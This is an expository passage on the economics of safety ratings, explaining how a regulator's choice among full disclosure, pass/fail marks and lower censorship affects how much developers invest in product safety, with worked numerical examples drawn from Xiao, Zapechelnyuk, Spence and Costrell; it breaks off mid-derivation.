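# Safety ratings as an incentive: how disclosure can make developers invest without payments

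## How could publishing a safety rating make a developer invest?

A safety rating is a public statement about how safe a product is, made by someone other than the seller. In 1894, American fire underwriters set up an electrical testing bureau, the forerunner of the certifier Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The bureau tested fittings and devices for a fee and reported on their safety. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of the economics of such schemes, note that these reports let good manufacturers distinguish themselves from inferior competitors. A rating can also change what a manufacturer builds, because a firm that expects its product's safety to become public has a reason to spend on it beforehand. Economists treat this second effect as a design problem, in which a regulator that wants safer products but can only publish information must decide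 how much to publish.

Safety costs money, and buyers usually cannot see it. Using the product helps less than one might expect. Dranove and Jin give the example of a car owner who cannot tell why the brakes wore out early, and note that experience helps little with things people rarely buy, such as open-heart surgery. Buyers who cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one will pay the same for both, so a developer that spends more on safety earns less. Albano and Lizzeri (1997) start from this problem in *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*. They argue that markets can be very inefficient when quality is costly and buyers do not observe it, and that producers' incentive to supply quality depends on the information buyers have.

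The design of a safety rating would not matter if the regulator could pay developers for each improvement or fine them for each shortfall. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024), the fullest treatment of the problem, shows that payments which vary with performance can provide the same incentives as the market's response to a rating. But such payments are often unavailable. Sometimes the law forbids them, and sometimes they are impractical. Certifiers, for instance, usually have to charge a flat fee in advance. Such payments can also invite corruption, because a certifier that could tamper with its results, and earned more from good ones, would be tempted to sell them. Public policy has itself moved some way towards relying on buyers. Dranove and Jin observe that government inspectors once reported mainly to officials who could fine or close a failing business, and now increasingly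 report to consumers, whose choices decide what happens to the low scorers.

A firm with a bad safety rating may go on selling to anyone who still wants its product, whereas a licensing requirement keeps firms without a licence out of the market.

### The parties and the order of moves

Xiao describes a principal who designs the rating, an agent who receives it and a market that responds to it. For safety ratings, the principal is the regulator, the agent is the developer (any firm that makes the product), and the market is whoever rewards the developer after seeing the rating.

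Two quantities describe the developer. Its safety quality, q, is a number for how safe its product is, which it raises by spending. Its ability, θ (theta), is its efficiency at producing safety. Reaching quality q costs the developer c(q)/θ, so high ability means low cost. Events then run in this order:

1. The developer learns its own ability. The regulator does not know it, but does know the ability distribution, that is, how common each level of ability is among developers.
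2. The regulator announces a rating rule, which turns safety quality into a published result, and commits itself to following it.
3. The developer chooses its quality, bears the cost, and decides whether to be rated.
4. The market sees the result, or sees that there is none, works out what quality to expect, and pays the developer accordingly.

The developer wants to maximize what the market pays it, w, minus its cost of quality, c(q)/θ. The regulator, in Xiao's leading case, wants to maximize average quality and gives no weight to the developer's costs. Xiao offers several justifications for this difference in goals. The one that fits safety best is that investment benefits people other than the firm and its customers, and the developer has no reason to count those benefits.

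The second step depends on developers believing that the regulator will keep to its announced rule. If a regulator promises to publish only "pass" or "fail", but developers suspect that it will release the exact scores later, they will invest with the exact scores in mind and the announced rule will have no effect. Some certifiers guard against this. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, report that bodies such as UL typically keep the exact test results of participating firms confidential.

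The market must also know the rating rule. Zubrickas (2015), in *Optimal Grading*, compares teachers whose grading rule employers can see with teachers whose rule they cannot. When employers cannot see the rule, a good grade is worth the same on the job market however freely the teacher awards it. The teacher can then reward students with grades without giving anything up, and Zubrickas finds that grades end up compressed and, over time, inflated. Xiao avoids this by making the rule public, so buyers will pay little for a pass if the standard is low.

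Another assumption is that one rule applies to every developer. This would follow if the regulator did not know each developer's ability, but Zubrickas notes that such ignorance is not strictly necessary. A teacher who knows each student's ability but may grade only the exam script faces the same problem in a large class. A regulator that must hold all firms to one published standard is in the same position, even if it has a fair idea which firms can achieve safety at low cost.

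Finally, the basic model has no measurement error. The developer gets exactly the quality it pays for, and the rating is based on that exact quality. Xiao adds that the regulator need not observe quality directly, as long as the test measures it.

### Four rating rules

A rating rule can be any announced link between quality and the published result. Most of the argument uses four simple rules, two of which need a pass mark, the lowest quality that earns a pass or gets published.

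- Under no disclosure, the regulator publishes nothing, whatever the quality. An inspection report that goes only into an official file is an example.
- Under full disclosure, it publishes quality exactly. The EnergyGuide label on large appliances in the United States, which Harbaugh and Rasmusen describe, gives the appliance's energy use and its expected energy cost.
- A pass/fail rating reports only whether quality reaches the pass mark. The Energy Star label tells a shopper that an appliance met a standard for low energy use, without the figure. Bar examinations for lawyers often work in the same way.
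- Lower censorship publishes exact quality at or above the pass mark and nothing below it. Xiao's example is a school that releases precise scores, or class ranks, above a failing grade.

Pass/fail ratings and lower censorship work the same way for developers below the standard. Above it, a pass/fail rating gives the same result to a developer that barely qualified and one that far exceeded the standard, while lower censorship distinguishes between them.

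Rating rules can be more elaborate. For example, a school may set several cutoffs and award a "low pass" to scores between the first and second. A regulator may also use a random rating, in which products of the same quality can receive different published results with set probabilities. It might check or disclose only some products, chosen by an algorithm.

### What the market pays, and what it pays for no rating

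The market reward equals expected quality, which is the average quality that buyers should expect given the result they see and the rule that produced it. Xiao and other authors call it the "wage", because in their first example the rated party is a student and the buyers are employers. The usual justification is that buyers compete. If a result implies an average quality of 3, a buyer who offers 2 will lose the deal to one who offers 2.5, and the bidding stops only at 3.

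A firm's reward for a good rating may be a higher price, more customers, or a better valuation from investors. *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) models the firm's side more explicitly. In Xiao's account of that model, the firm sets its own price and consumers buy if the product at that price is better than their alternative, so the firm benefits from a better certificate through both price and sales.

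Xiao points out that setting the reward equal to quality, one for one, is mostly a choice of units. If buyers pay some other amount for safety, one can measure quality by what they will pay for it and adjust the cost function to match. Where buyers care little about safety, each unit of quality in the new measure is expensive to produce, so a rating gives developers little incentive to invest.

Xiao concludes that a developer that declines to be rated receives nothing, even though the regulator imposes no penalty. Buyers see nothing that depends on an unrated developer's quality, so its reward is the same whatever it spends, and it therefore spends nothing. Buyers can work this out, so they expect a quality of zero and pay zero.

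The argument is sound within the model, but it depends on the rating being the only way for buyers to learn about quality. Dranove and Jin list brands, warranties and word of mouth among the alternatives, and consider brand and experience the most common, though rarely sufficient. An unrated firm with a reputation to protect would therefore keep some reason to invest. Zero is also best read as the quality a developer reaches without spending anything, which need not mean a worthless or dangerous product. *Inputs or Outputs* (Camboni and Carnehl, 2025), a study of which aspects of performance a certifier should test, allows for this by giving every producer a baseline quality before any investment.

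### From school grades and product certificates

Xiao's model builds on economic research on school standards and grading. The research on standards began with Becker and Rosen in 1992 and Costrell in 1994. As Zubrickas describes it, a policy maker looks for the passing score that most improves students' knowledge, given that students dislike studying and will respond to whatever score it sets. Several parts of Zubrickas's own model reappear in Xiao's: students who privately know their ability, an effort cost divided by that ability, and a teacher who can reward them only with grades. But in Zubrickas's model, employers pay for the ability that a grade implies, and the knowledge itself earns the student nothing. *Inducing Effort Through Grades* (Rodina and Farragut, 2020) instead studies grades that encourage students to invest in their own productivity, and in Xiao's main model too, the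 market pays for the quality that the agent has actually produced. Paying for quality suits safety, since the buyer of a safer product benefits from its safety and not from the maker's talent.

The other source of this idea is research on certifiers. In *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), Albano and Lizzeri found that a certifier between seller and buyers strengthens the seller's incentive to provide quality, though quality remains lower than it would be if buyers could observe it fully. Zapechelnyuk later studied which certificate best motivates producers to improve. Both lines of work concern students or products in general, with safety as one kind of product quality.

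An older and larger body of work on certification instead treats quality as already fixed and studies how much of it the certifier will or should reveal. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, found that even a regulator interested only in transparency may prefer a less precise certificate, because more sellers will then seek one.

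In Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model, a pass/fail certificate can leave buyers better informed than exact scores because more firms apply for it. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, buyers pay the quality they expect, and applying for a certificate costs every firm the same, say 0.4. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only firms with quality above 0.8 apply. A firm at exactly 0.8 earns 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 with a certificate, and also 0.4 without one, since that is the average quality of the firms below it. If the certifier instead sets a pass mark of 0.5 and publishes only passes, a pass is worth 0.75 and having no certificate is worth 0.25. The difference, 0.5, exceeds the cost, so every firm with quality of at least 0.5 applies. Buyers' average squared error about quality is then roughly 0.021, compared with 0.043 under exact scores.

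The certificate in that example makes no firm safer, because firms decide only whether to apply and their products stay the same. This can be true even when certification takes costly effort. In *Labels* (2026), sellers take expensive actions to earn a certificate, but the actions only signal a quality that was already settled. In the problem Xiao and Zapechelnyuk study, the regulator announces the rule before developers finish their products, and judges the rule by what they go on to build. A coarse rating therefore needs a different defence there. Being rated is free in the basic model, so developers need no encouragement to apply, and the case for a pass mark rests on whether it makes them spend more than they would if buyers saw everything. When quality is fixed, a firm without a certificate may still be fairly good, like those worth 0.4 on average in the example, but when developers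 choose quality, an unrated firm has had no reason to be good.

### The cost function

Comparing rules numerically requires a specific cost function, and the simplest that meets Xiao's conditions is c(q) = q²/2. The conditions are that zero quality costs nothing, that the first small improvement costs almost nothing, and that each further improvement costs at least as much as the one before. Doubling quality quadruples the cost, so a developer of ability 1 has a cost of 0.5 at quality 1 and 2 at quality 2. The costs for a developer of ability 2 are half as large, 0.25 and 1.

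Because the cost is divided by θ, an able developer saves the same proportion at every level of quality. Xiao also considers developers that start with different amounts of quality and pay only for what they add, and shows that the results can extend to that case. Camboni and Carnehl give all producers the same cost of effort, but able producers get more quality from each unit of effort. If effort e costs e²/2 and yields quality λe, where λ is the producer's productivity, then quality q costs q²/(2λ²). Apart from the baseline quality in their model, this is the same cost function with θ equal to λ².

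## How does the market's reward depend on the rating and on expected safety?

The easiest case is a single developer whose ability the regulator and the buyers both know. Usually only the developer knows its own costs, so this case leaves out a serious practical difficulty, but it shows where a rating's incentive comes from and how strong it can get. Costs are again quadratic, so quality q costs the developer q²/(2θ).

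### Expectations and investment

The market's reward for a rating result is the average quality that buyers expect given that result. Their expectation depends on what the developer does, which depends on the reward, so the reward and the developer's behavior are determined together.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes a loop of this kind in hiring. Employers offer wages based on their beliefs about how productive people with different amounts of education are. Applicants see the offers and decide how much education to get. After hiring, employers find out how productive the new workers are, revise their beliefs and make new offers to the next group. When a full round gives employers no reason to change their beliefs, Spence calls the beliefs self-confirming and the situation an equilibrium.

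The same loop applies to a safety rating. Suppose the regulator awards a pass for any quality of at least 1, and buyers at first guess that a typical passing product has quality 1.4, so they pay 1.4 for one. A developer of ability 1 can pass by building to exactly 1, and spending more brings no extra reward, so it builds to 1. Buyers eventually find that passing products are less safe than they thought, and the reward falls to 1. The developer still gains 0.5 by passing (a reward of 1 less a cost of 0.5), so it keeps building to 1, which is now the quality buyers expect.

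Xiao's model leaves out the period of trial and error. Buyers know the rating rule and the developer's incentives, and they form the right expectation at once. This assumption is stronger for safety than for most kinds of quality, since people can use an unsafe product for years before anything goes wrong.

Without disclosure, every developer is in the position of one that declines to be rated, so it spends nothing on safety and buyers pay it nothing. Knowing the developer's ability does not help buyers, because it lets them calculate exactly what safety would cost the firm but not whether the firm has spent the money.

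The developer loses from this too. If it could prove it had built to quality 1, it would earn 1 at a cost of 0.5. Since it cannot, it earns nothing, and it would be better off if a regulator published its quality.

### Full disclosure

When the regulator publishes quality exactly, a developer that builds to quality q earns q. Each extra unit of quality therefore adds 1 to its reward. The cost of an extra unit (the marginal cost, or the slope of the cost function) is q/θ, which starts near zero and rises as quality improves. The developer keeps improving its product while the next unit costs less than 1, and stops when q/θ = 1, which means q = θ. For a developer of ability 1, the figures are:

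| Quality | Reward under full disclosure | Cost | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The developer chooses quality 1, although it would still make a net gain at 1.5 and would break even at 2. A regulator that wants more safety could try to raise the developer's choice within this range.

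Quality θ is also the best outcome for the developer and its buyers taken together, because it maximizes the value of safety to buyers minus its cost. A regulator that cared only about those two parties should publish everything. The case for any other policy depends on a benefit to other people, so Xiao assumes that the regulator wants more quality than full disclosure produces. If the regulator wanted less, it could add random noise to the results, which would weaken the reward for each extra unit of quality and discourage investment.

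### The highest pass mark a developer will accept

Under a pass/fail rating, the developer no longer gains from small improvements. Any quality below the pass mark earns nothing, and any quality above it costs more without earning more. Only two choices make sense, which are to spend nothing or to build to exactly the pass mark. Call the pass mark q₀. Meeting it brings a reward of q₀ and costs q₀²/(2θ), so the developer is willing as long as

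q₀²/(2θ) ≤ q₀, or q₀ ≤ 2θ.

The regulator can therefore set the pass mark at twice the quality that full disclosure would produce. A developer of ability 1 then builds to quality 2, spends 2 and makes no profit. The last bit of quality costs the developer twice what buyers pay for it. It would build to a lower quality if buyers paid for that quality, but a product of quality 1.9 earns the same as one of quality 0.

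Full disclosure raises quality until the marginal cost of a unit equals the reward for it, whereas the highest acceptable pass mark raises quality until the average cost does. When each unit costs more than the one before, the average cost is always lower than the marginal cost, so the pass mark leads to higher quality. Xiao shows that this holds for every cost function that meets the model's conditions, and that the highest acceptable mark always solves c(q) = θq.

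But the pass mark has to be set at the right level. The next table shows what a developer of ability 1 does at different pass marks, under a pass/fail rating and under lower censorship, which publishes exact quality at or above the pass mark.

| Pass mark | Quality under a pass/fail rating | Quality under lower censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
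| 2.1 | 0 | 0 |

With a pass/fail rating, a low mark leads to lower quality than full disclosure, because the developer has no reason to exceed it. Lower censorship avoids this, since the developer can ignore a low mark and build to quality 1, as it would under full disclosure. Neither rule protects a regulator that sets the mark too high. The best mark is 2, where the developer is indifferent between complying and giving up. Setting it at 1.9 loses only 0.1 of quality, but at 2.1 the developer gives up and all the quality is lost. A cautious regulator would therefore set the mark slightly below 2 to leave the developer some profit, which is 0.095 at a mark of 1.9.

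The limit of 2θ also assumes that a failing product earns nothing. If the rating is new and buyers still pay 0.2 for products that fail, the highest mark a developer of ability 1 would accept drops from 2 to about 1.77. If they paid 0.5, it would drop to 1, and the advantage over full disclosure would be gone. In the model, these payments should not last, because a developer that fails deliberately spends nothing on safety, and buyers who discover this will stop paying. If the mark is low enough that the developer passes anyway, buyers may never discover their mistake, but then it does no harm.

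*A Simple Model of Educational Standards* (Costrell, 1994) makes the same kind of calculation for schools. Students weigh leisure against future earnings. Employers can see only whether someone graduated, so they learn how productive graduates are as a group and pay them accordingly. Each student has a highest standard they are willing to meet, at which graduating and making no effort are equally attractive. If students are nearly alike, Costrell finds, giving employers perfect information would lower achievement, because a pass/fail standard can "maneuver students into less leisure than they would like". When students differ as much as Costrell considers likely, perfect information raises achievement instead, because a single pass mark cannot suit students with very different abilities.

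Costrell took the pass/fail system as a fact about the American labour market of the time. Schools had little reason to send out transcripts, and many firms avoided asking for them because they feared action by the federal agency that enforces equal employment law. The rating's incentive depends on such gaps in what employers know. If buyers could see exact quality from some other source, a developer of ability 1 facing a mark of 2 would build to a quality of 1, fail, and still receive a reward of 1.

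There is a little evidence that students respond to pass marks in this way. Costrell cites a 1992 study by Jonathan Jacobson of American states that introduced minimum-competency tests for graduation. The performance of the weakest fifth of students improved, while that of the middle three fifths got worse. This resembles the effect of a low pass mark in a pass/fail system, which leads students who would have done less to do more and reduces the pressure on those who would have done more. But Costrell points out that the decline was concentrated among college-bound students, whom the model leaves out. They presumably had reasons to study that did not depend on a diploma, so their decline needs another explanation.

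### Why coarse results do not mislead buyers

In the model, buyers can work out how safe a passing product is, even though a pass/fail rating doesn't show how far a product exceeds the mark. All passing products earn the same reward, and safer ones cost more to make, so no developer builds beyond the mark. A buyer who knows this can infer that a passing product is exactly as safe as the mark requires.

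The same reasoning applies to a rating with several levels. Suppose a regulator awards bronze from quality 0.5, silver from 1 and gold from 1.5. Every developer that wants silver builds to exactly 1, since 1.2 would earn it the same medal at a higher cost. Buyers can then treat bronze, silver and gold as meaning 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Xiao, who credits Zapechelnyuk with an earlier version of the argument, concludes that under any rating without randomness the developer's reward equals its actual quality. (Under a random rating, a particular developer may earn more or less than its quality.)

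A product that passes at a mark of 1.5 has a quality of at least 1.5. Buyers who trust the regulator will therefore value a pass at 1.5 or more, even if they distrust developers.

In equilibrium, buyers of a passing product know as much about its safety as they would under full disclosure. The two systems differ in what buyers would see if the developer had done less. If a developer of ability 1 chose quality 1, buyers would see the 1 and pay for it under full disclosure, but under a pass mark of 2 they would see a fail and pay nothing. The developer spends more under the coarse rating because it gets no credit for moderate safety.

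Zapechelnyuk treats certification as delegation, like a manager letting a subordinate decide from a limited set of options. The regulator in effect chooses a list of quality levels that earn credit, and the developer picks one. For one developer of known ability, the best list has a single entry besides zero. Suppose a regulator offers gold at quality 2, then adds silver at quality 1 to recognise partial effort. After its costs, the developer keeps nothing from gold and 0.5 from silver, so it chooses silver and quality halves. Even if the lower award were set at 0.25, the developer would keep about 0.22 and still choose it over gold.

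No other rule, even a random one, can make this developer choose quality above 2θ. Buyers with correct expectations pay, on average, an amount equal to the quality they get. The developer will not spend more than it receives on average, so its cost, q²/(2θ), cannot exceed q. This means q cannot exceed 2θ. To get higher quality, a regulator would need money from a source other than the buyers.

The inference argument depends on the developer having precise control over its quality, as Xiao acknowledges. In *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard* (Saeedi and Shourideh, 2026), the result the rater observes depends partly on luck, so a pass covers products of varying quality, some well above the mark, and buyers pay the average for all of them. Saeedi and Shourideh find that if extra effort makes good results steadily more likely relative to bad ones, full disclosure produces the most effort,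 because giving different results the same rating only narrows the gap in reward between good and bad ones.

### Steeper and flatter costs

The factor of two comes from the quadratic cost function. A more general version is c(q) = q^k/k, where k > 1 measures how steeply costs rise. Doubling quality multiplies the cost by 2^k, so the cost quadruples when k = 2 and rises eightfold when k = 3.

Under full disclosure, the developer stops when marginal cost equals the reward for another unit. Marginal cost is now q^(k−1)/θ, so

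q^(k−1) = θ, or q = θ^(1/(k−1)).

With a pass mark, it complies as long as the total cost does not exceed the total reward. The highest mark it accepts satisfies q^k/(kθ) = q, which gives

q^(k−1) = kθ, or q = (kθ)^(1/(k−1)).

The best pass mark is k^(1/(k−1)) times the quality under full disclosure. This ratio does not depend on the developer's ability, so the proportional gain is the same for efficient and inefficient developers, provided the regulator can set a separate pass mark for each.

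| k | Increase in cost when quality doubles | Best pass mark relative to full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 times | 2 |
| 3 | 8 times | 1.73 |
| 5 | 32 times | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 1.29 |

The gain from a pass mark shrinks as costs get steeper. With k = 10, a developer under full disclosure already stops near the level where further improvement becomes prohibitively expensive, so no rating can push it much further. With k near 1, costs rise almost in proportion to quality, and the gain approaches a factor of 2.72. A pass mark is therefore most useful where developers could improve much further at moderate cost but have stopped because the market would pay slightly too little for the next improvement.

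A regulator would need to know both θ and k to find the highest mark, and a mistake about k can lead it to set the mark too high. Suppose it assumes k = 2 for a developer of ability 1 and sets the mark at 2, but k is actually 3. Reaching quality 2 would then cost 8/3 (about 2.67) for a reward of 2, so the developer would give up.

### When buyers pay for only part of the value of safety

So far, we have assumed that buyers pay the full value of the safety they expect. Often they will pay less, because some of the benefit goes to other people. Good brakes protect pedestrians as well as the driver, but a driver choosing a car may think mainly of the people inside it. Saeedi and Shourideh allow for such gaps in their model. They give the example of ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, where firms' actions benefit people who are not paying for them.

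Let λ (lambda) be the share of the value of safety that buyers pay for, so that the reward is λ times expected quality. With quadratic costs, another unit of quality now brings in λ, and the developer under full disclosure stops at

q = λθ.

It accepts a pass mark as long as q₀²/(2θ) ≤ λq₀, so the highest one is

q₀ = 2λθ.

Both qualities shrink in proportion to λ. If buyers pay for a quarter of the value of safety, a developer of ability 1 builds to 0.25 under full disclosure and to 0.5 under the best pass mark. The pass mark still doubles quality, but only to half of what full disclosure would achieve if buyers paid in full. At λ = 0, both qualities are zero. A rating can inform buyers about safety, and a pass mark can increase investment for a given willingness to pay, but a rating cannot create demand for safety.

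A low λ has the same effect as low ability because only the product λθ matters. A developer with high ability whose buyers care little about safety may therefore invest as little as one with low ability whose buyers care a lot. A regulator can also set the mark too high by overestimating λ. Suppose it assumes that λ is 1 and sets a mark of 2 for a developer of ability 1. If buyers pay for only nine tenths of the value, the highest mark the developer will accept is 1.8, so it invests nothing.

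A pass mark can fully make up for the benefits that buyers don't pay for if they pay for at least half of the total. Suppose each unit of quality is worth 1 to society, of which buyers pay λ. The quality that maximises total benefit less cost is still θ, as it was when buyers received all the benefit. Full disclosure leads to lower quality than this whenever λ is below 1. The highest pass mark a developer will accept is 2λθ, so a pass mark can achieve quality θ if λ is at least one half. With λ = 0.6, a developer of ability 1 chooses a quality of 0.6 under full disclosure, and the regulator can raise this to the optimum with a pass mark of 1. With λ = 0.3, the highest acceptable mark is 0.6, so quality stays below the optimum. A payment of 1 − λ for each unit of quality would close the gap, but the regulator in this problem has no money to pay it.

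### How this differs from Spence's signalling

A safety rating differs from education in Spence's model, though both can produce a choice between zero and a threshold. In Spence's main example, workers in Group I produce 1 and workers in Group II produce 2. A level of education y costs Group I an amount y, and Group II half as much. Suppose employers believe that anyone with education of at least y* produces 2, and that everyone else produces 1. Workers then choose either no education or y*, because stopping partway or going past y* would add cost without raising the wage. Group I does better with no education if 1 > 2 − y*, and Group II does better at y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Employers' beliefs are therefore correct whenever y* lies between 1 and 2.

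Education in this example adds nothing to what a worker produces and only helps employers tell the groups apart. If the threshold y* rises from 1.1 to 1.9, members of Group II spend 0.95 instead of 0.55, and employers learn nothing more. Raising a safety pass mark from 1.1 to 1.9 also raises the cost to a developer of ability 1, from about 0.6 to about 1.8, but buyers get a product that is safer by 0.8. Spence did not insist that real education is useless, and noted that the model could allow for education that makes people more productive.

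A regulator also chooses its pass mark, whereas no one chooses y* in Spence's market. Any value between 1 and 2 sustains itself once employers believe in it, so there are infinitely many equilibria, and a market can get stuck in one that is worse for some people and better for no one. A regulator that announces a pass mark and checks products against it removes most of this arbitrariness, because buyers know a passing product meets the mark.

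Signalling can leave everyone worse off. If half the workers belong to Group I and employers cannot tell the groups apart, everyone earns 1.5. Once education becomes a signal, Group I earns 1, and Group II earns 2 but keeps less than 1.5 after paying for its education. In the safety model, the developer gets nothing without a rating, so being rated never leaves it worse off, even at the highest mark it will accept.

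Spence's model also depends on employers not knowing which group each worker belongs to. If they knew, they would pay the two groups 1 and 2 directly and no one would bother with education. Buyers need a safety rating even when they know a developer's ability, because the developer can always save money by leaving the safety out.

Spence describes equilibria in which everyone meets a requirement, so meeting it conveys no information about productivity. If half the workers are in each productivity group, employers might pay 1.5 to anyone with education of 0.4 and only 1 to anyone without it. Everyone would then pay for the education without becoming more productive. A pass mark that every developer meets also doesn't show which developers are able, but each developer has to make its product safer to reach it.

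## Does the best rating survive when only the developer knows its safety costs?

With quadratic costs, a developer of ability θ will accept any pass mark up to 2θ. A regulator that knew every developer's ability could set each one's mark at 2θ and double the quality that full disclosure produces. A regulator that knows only the distribution of abilities has to set one mark for everybody, which will be too high for some developers and lower than others would have accepted.

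Suppose there are two developers, with abilities 0.6 and 1. Separate marks of 1.2 and 2 would give an average quality of 1.6, while full disclosure gives 0.8. If the regulator sets one mark for both, a mark of 1.2, which both developers meet, gives an average of 1.2. A mark of 2, which only the abler developer meets, gives an average of 1, because the abler developer's quality rises by 0.8 while the other's falls by 1.2. The better single mark still beats full disclosure, but by only half as much as separate marks would.

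### Who gives up and who stretches

A developer gives up on the pass mark q₀ when reaching it costs more than the reward, that is, when c(q₀)/θ > q₀. The cutoff ability, at which a developer is indifferent between complying and giving up, is therefore

θ₀ = c(q₀)/q₀.

This is the average cost per unit of quality at the pass mark for a developer of ability 1. With quadratic costs, it equals q₀/2.

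Xiao shows that lower censorship divides developers into three groups:

- Exclusion: developers with ability below q₀/2 invest nothing.
- Bunching: developers with ability between q₀/2 and q₀ all build to exactly the pass mark. They would have stopped short of it under full disclosure.
- Full disclosure: developers with ability of q₀ or more ignore the mark and build to quality θ, as they would if the regulator published everything.

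The table gives the quality that developers of different ability choose when the pass mark is 0.6.

| Ability | Full disclosure | Lower censorship | Pass/fail rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The developer of ability 0.2 would have to spend 0.9 to earn 0.6, so it drops out, although it would have built a modestly safe product if the regulator had published exact quality. The developer of ability 0.35 spends about 0.51 to earn 0.6, and its quality is more than two thirds higher than it would have been if the regulator had published exact quality.

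A pass/fail rating has no full-disclosure group, because no developer gains by exceeding the mark. Pass/fail and lower censorship therefore differ only if some developers would want to exceed it. If the most able developer has ability 1 and the mark is 1 or higher, none would, and each developer chooses the same quality under both rules.

The range of abilities in the bunching group depends on how steeply costs rise. With the cost function q^k/k, the group runs from the cutoff ability θ₀ to kθ₀, so its ablest developer is twice as able as its least able at k = 2 and three times as able at k = 3.

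### Why gains and losses start out equal

Suppose abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the regulator replaces full disclosure with lower censorship at a mark of 0.6. Developers with ability below 0.3 stop investing. On a graph of quality against ability, the loss is a triangle with base and height 0.3 and area 0.045. Developers between 0.3 and 0.6 build higher quality than before. The increase shrinks from 0.3 at the cutoff to zero at ability 0.6, so the gain is a triangle of the same size. The gain and loss cancel, and average quality stays at 0.5. The same happens at any mark up to 1.

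Xiao uses a local version of this argument to test whether full disclosure can be improved anywhere along the scale. Suppose a regulator that publishes exact quality starts treating every quality from 0.4 to just under 0.6 as 0.4. A developer of ability 0.5, which would have built to 0.5, now keeps 0.24 after costs whether it builds to 0.4 or 0.6. Developers with abilities between 0.4 and 0.5 drop to 0.4, and those between 0.5 and 0.6 rise to 0.6. On a graph of quality against ability, the loss and the gain are triangles with an area of 0.005 each.

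The triangles have equal areas, so the effect on average quality depends on how many developers fall under each. The local threshold raises average quality if more developers have abilities just above 0.5 than just below it, and lowers it if more are just below.

The areas match for other cost functions too, although Xiao notes that the regions need not then be triangles. The reason lies in how a developer's profit changes with its ability. Multiply what the developer keeps by its ability, which gives

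U(θ) = θq − c(q).

Multiplying by ability doesn't change which quality is best for the developer. When θ rises slightly, U rises at the rate q. The developer may also adjust its quality, but it was already choosing the best one, so a small adjustment makes no difference to U. The area under the quality curve between two abilities therefore equals the difference in U between them. The local threshold changes nothing for developers of ability 0.4 or 0.6, so U at both ends and the area between them stay the same. This constraint applies to every rule without randomness, so the regulator can move quality from some developers to others but cannot add to the total area unless it makes the developers at the top of the range better off.

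Under such a rule, it cannot do that. Reward equals quality, so a developer that can choose any quality already does as well as possible. A pass mark above the highest ability makes even the most able developer worse off and shrinks the total area. With evenly spread abilities, a pass mark of 1.2 gives an average of 0.48, compared with 0.5 under full disclosure.

### The best rule for a given distribution

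A probability density describes how common each ability is. With a density of 2θ on abilities from 0 to 1, for example, developers of ability 0.8 are twice as common as developers of ability 0.4. A density is single-peaked if it rises to one highest point and then falls, or if it only rises or only falls.

Zapechelnyuk showed that lower censorship, which the paper calls quality assurance, is the best rule without randomness whenever the ability density is single-peaked and the regulator wants the highest average quality. A pass/fail rating is equally good if developers are similar enough, which with quadratic costs means that the most able developer is at most twice as able as the least able.

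A market where abilities run from 0.5 to 1 just meets this condition. A pass mark of 1 is the highest that the least able developer accepts, and the most able would build to a quality of 1 anyway, so everyone builds to 1. If less able developers are more common, for example with density 8(1−θ), average quality under full disclosure would be 0.667. The pass mark raises it by half, to 1, without excluding anyone.

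Xiao extends the result to markets where developers differ more in ability. If developers become more common with every step up in ability, a pass/fail rating is optimal however wide the range, and the best pass mark is higher than the quality the ablest developer would choose under full disclosure. If developers become less common with every step up, the best rule is lower censorship with a mark that the least able developer is only just willing to meet, so every developer meets it. Rodina and Farragut found a similar pattern for grades. According to Xiao, they found that a failing grade combined with exact scores works best when low ability is sufficiently common, and that two or three letter grades work best when high ability is sufficiently common.

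The triangles explain this pattern. Where the density is falling, any gap in the published scale loses more than it gains, so the regulator should publish exactly. Where the density is rising, gaps gain more than they lose, and wide gaps do better than narrow ones. When the density rises and then falls, the best scale has one wide gap from zero up to the pass mark, which covers the rising part, and is exact above that. If the scale starts below anything the least able developers would choose, the regulator can raise the mark to the highest level they accept without losing anyone.

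To find the best mark, consider raising the cutoff ability θ₀ by a small amount h, which raises the pass mark by 2h.

1. The developers between θ₀ and θ₀ + h give up. If f(θ₀) is the density at the cutoff, their share is f(θ₀)h, and each of them was supplying q₀. The loss is q₀f(θ₀)h.
2. Everyone in the bunching group improves by 2h. The group covers abilities from θ₀ to 2θ₀, a range of width θ₀, so if its average density is A, its share of developers is Aθ₀. The gain is 2h × Aθ₀, which is q₀Ah because q₀ = 2θ₀.

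The regulator should keep raising the mark as long as A is greater than f(θ₀), and stop when

A = f(θ₀).

The average density over the bunching group should equal the density at the cutoff. If A is below f(θ₀) at the lowest ability, the regulator should exclude nobody. Xiao shows that when the density has a single peak strictly inside the range, the best mark always puts the most common ability inside the bunching group.

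To use this condition, a regulator needs to know how safety costs are distributed across developers, but not each developer's own costs. That is much less than it would need to set individual marks, though it may still be more than a regulator can learn about an industry with only a few firms.

### When able developers are common

Suppose developers' abilities θ run from just above 0 to 1 with density 2θ, so the share with ability below θ is θ². Under full disclosure each developer chooses a safety level equal to its ability, and average safety is 2/3.

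If the regulator sets a mark of 1 or more, developers with ability of at least q₀/2 pass and build to q₀. Their share is 1 − q₀²/4, which makes the average quality

q₀(1 − q₀²/4).

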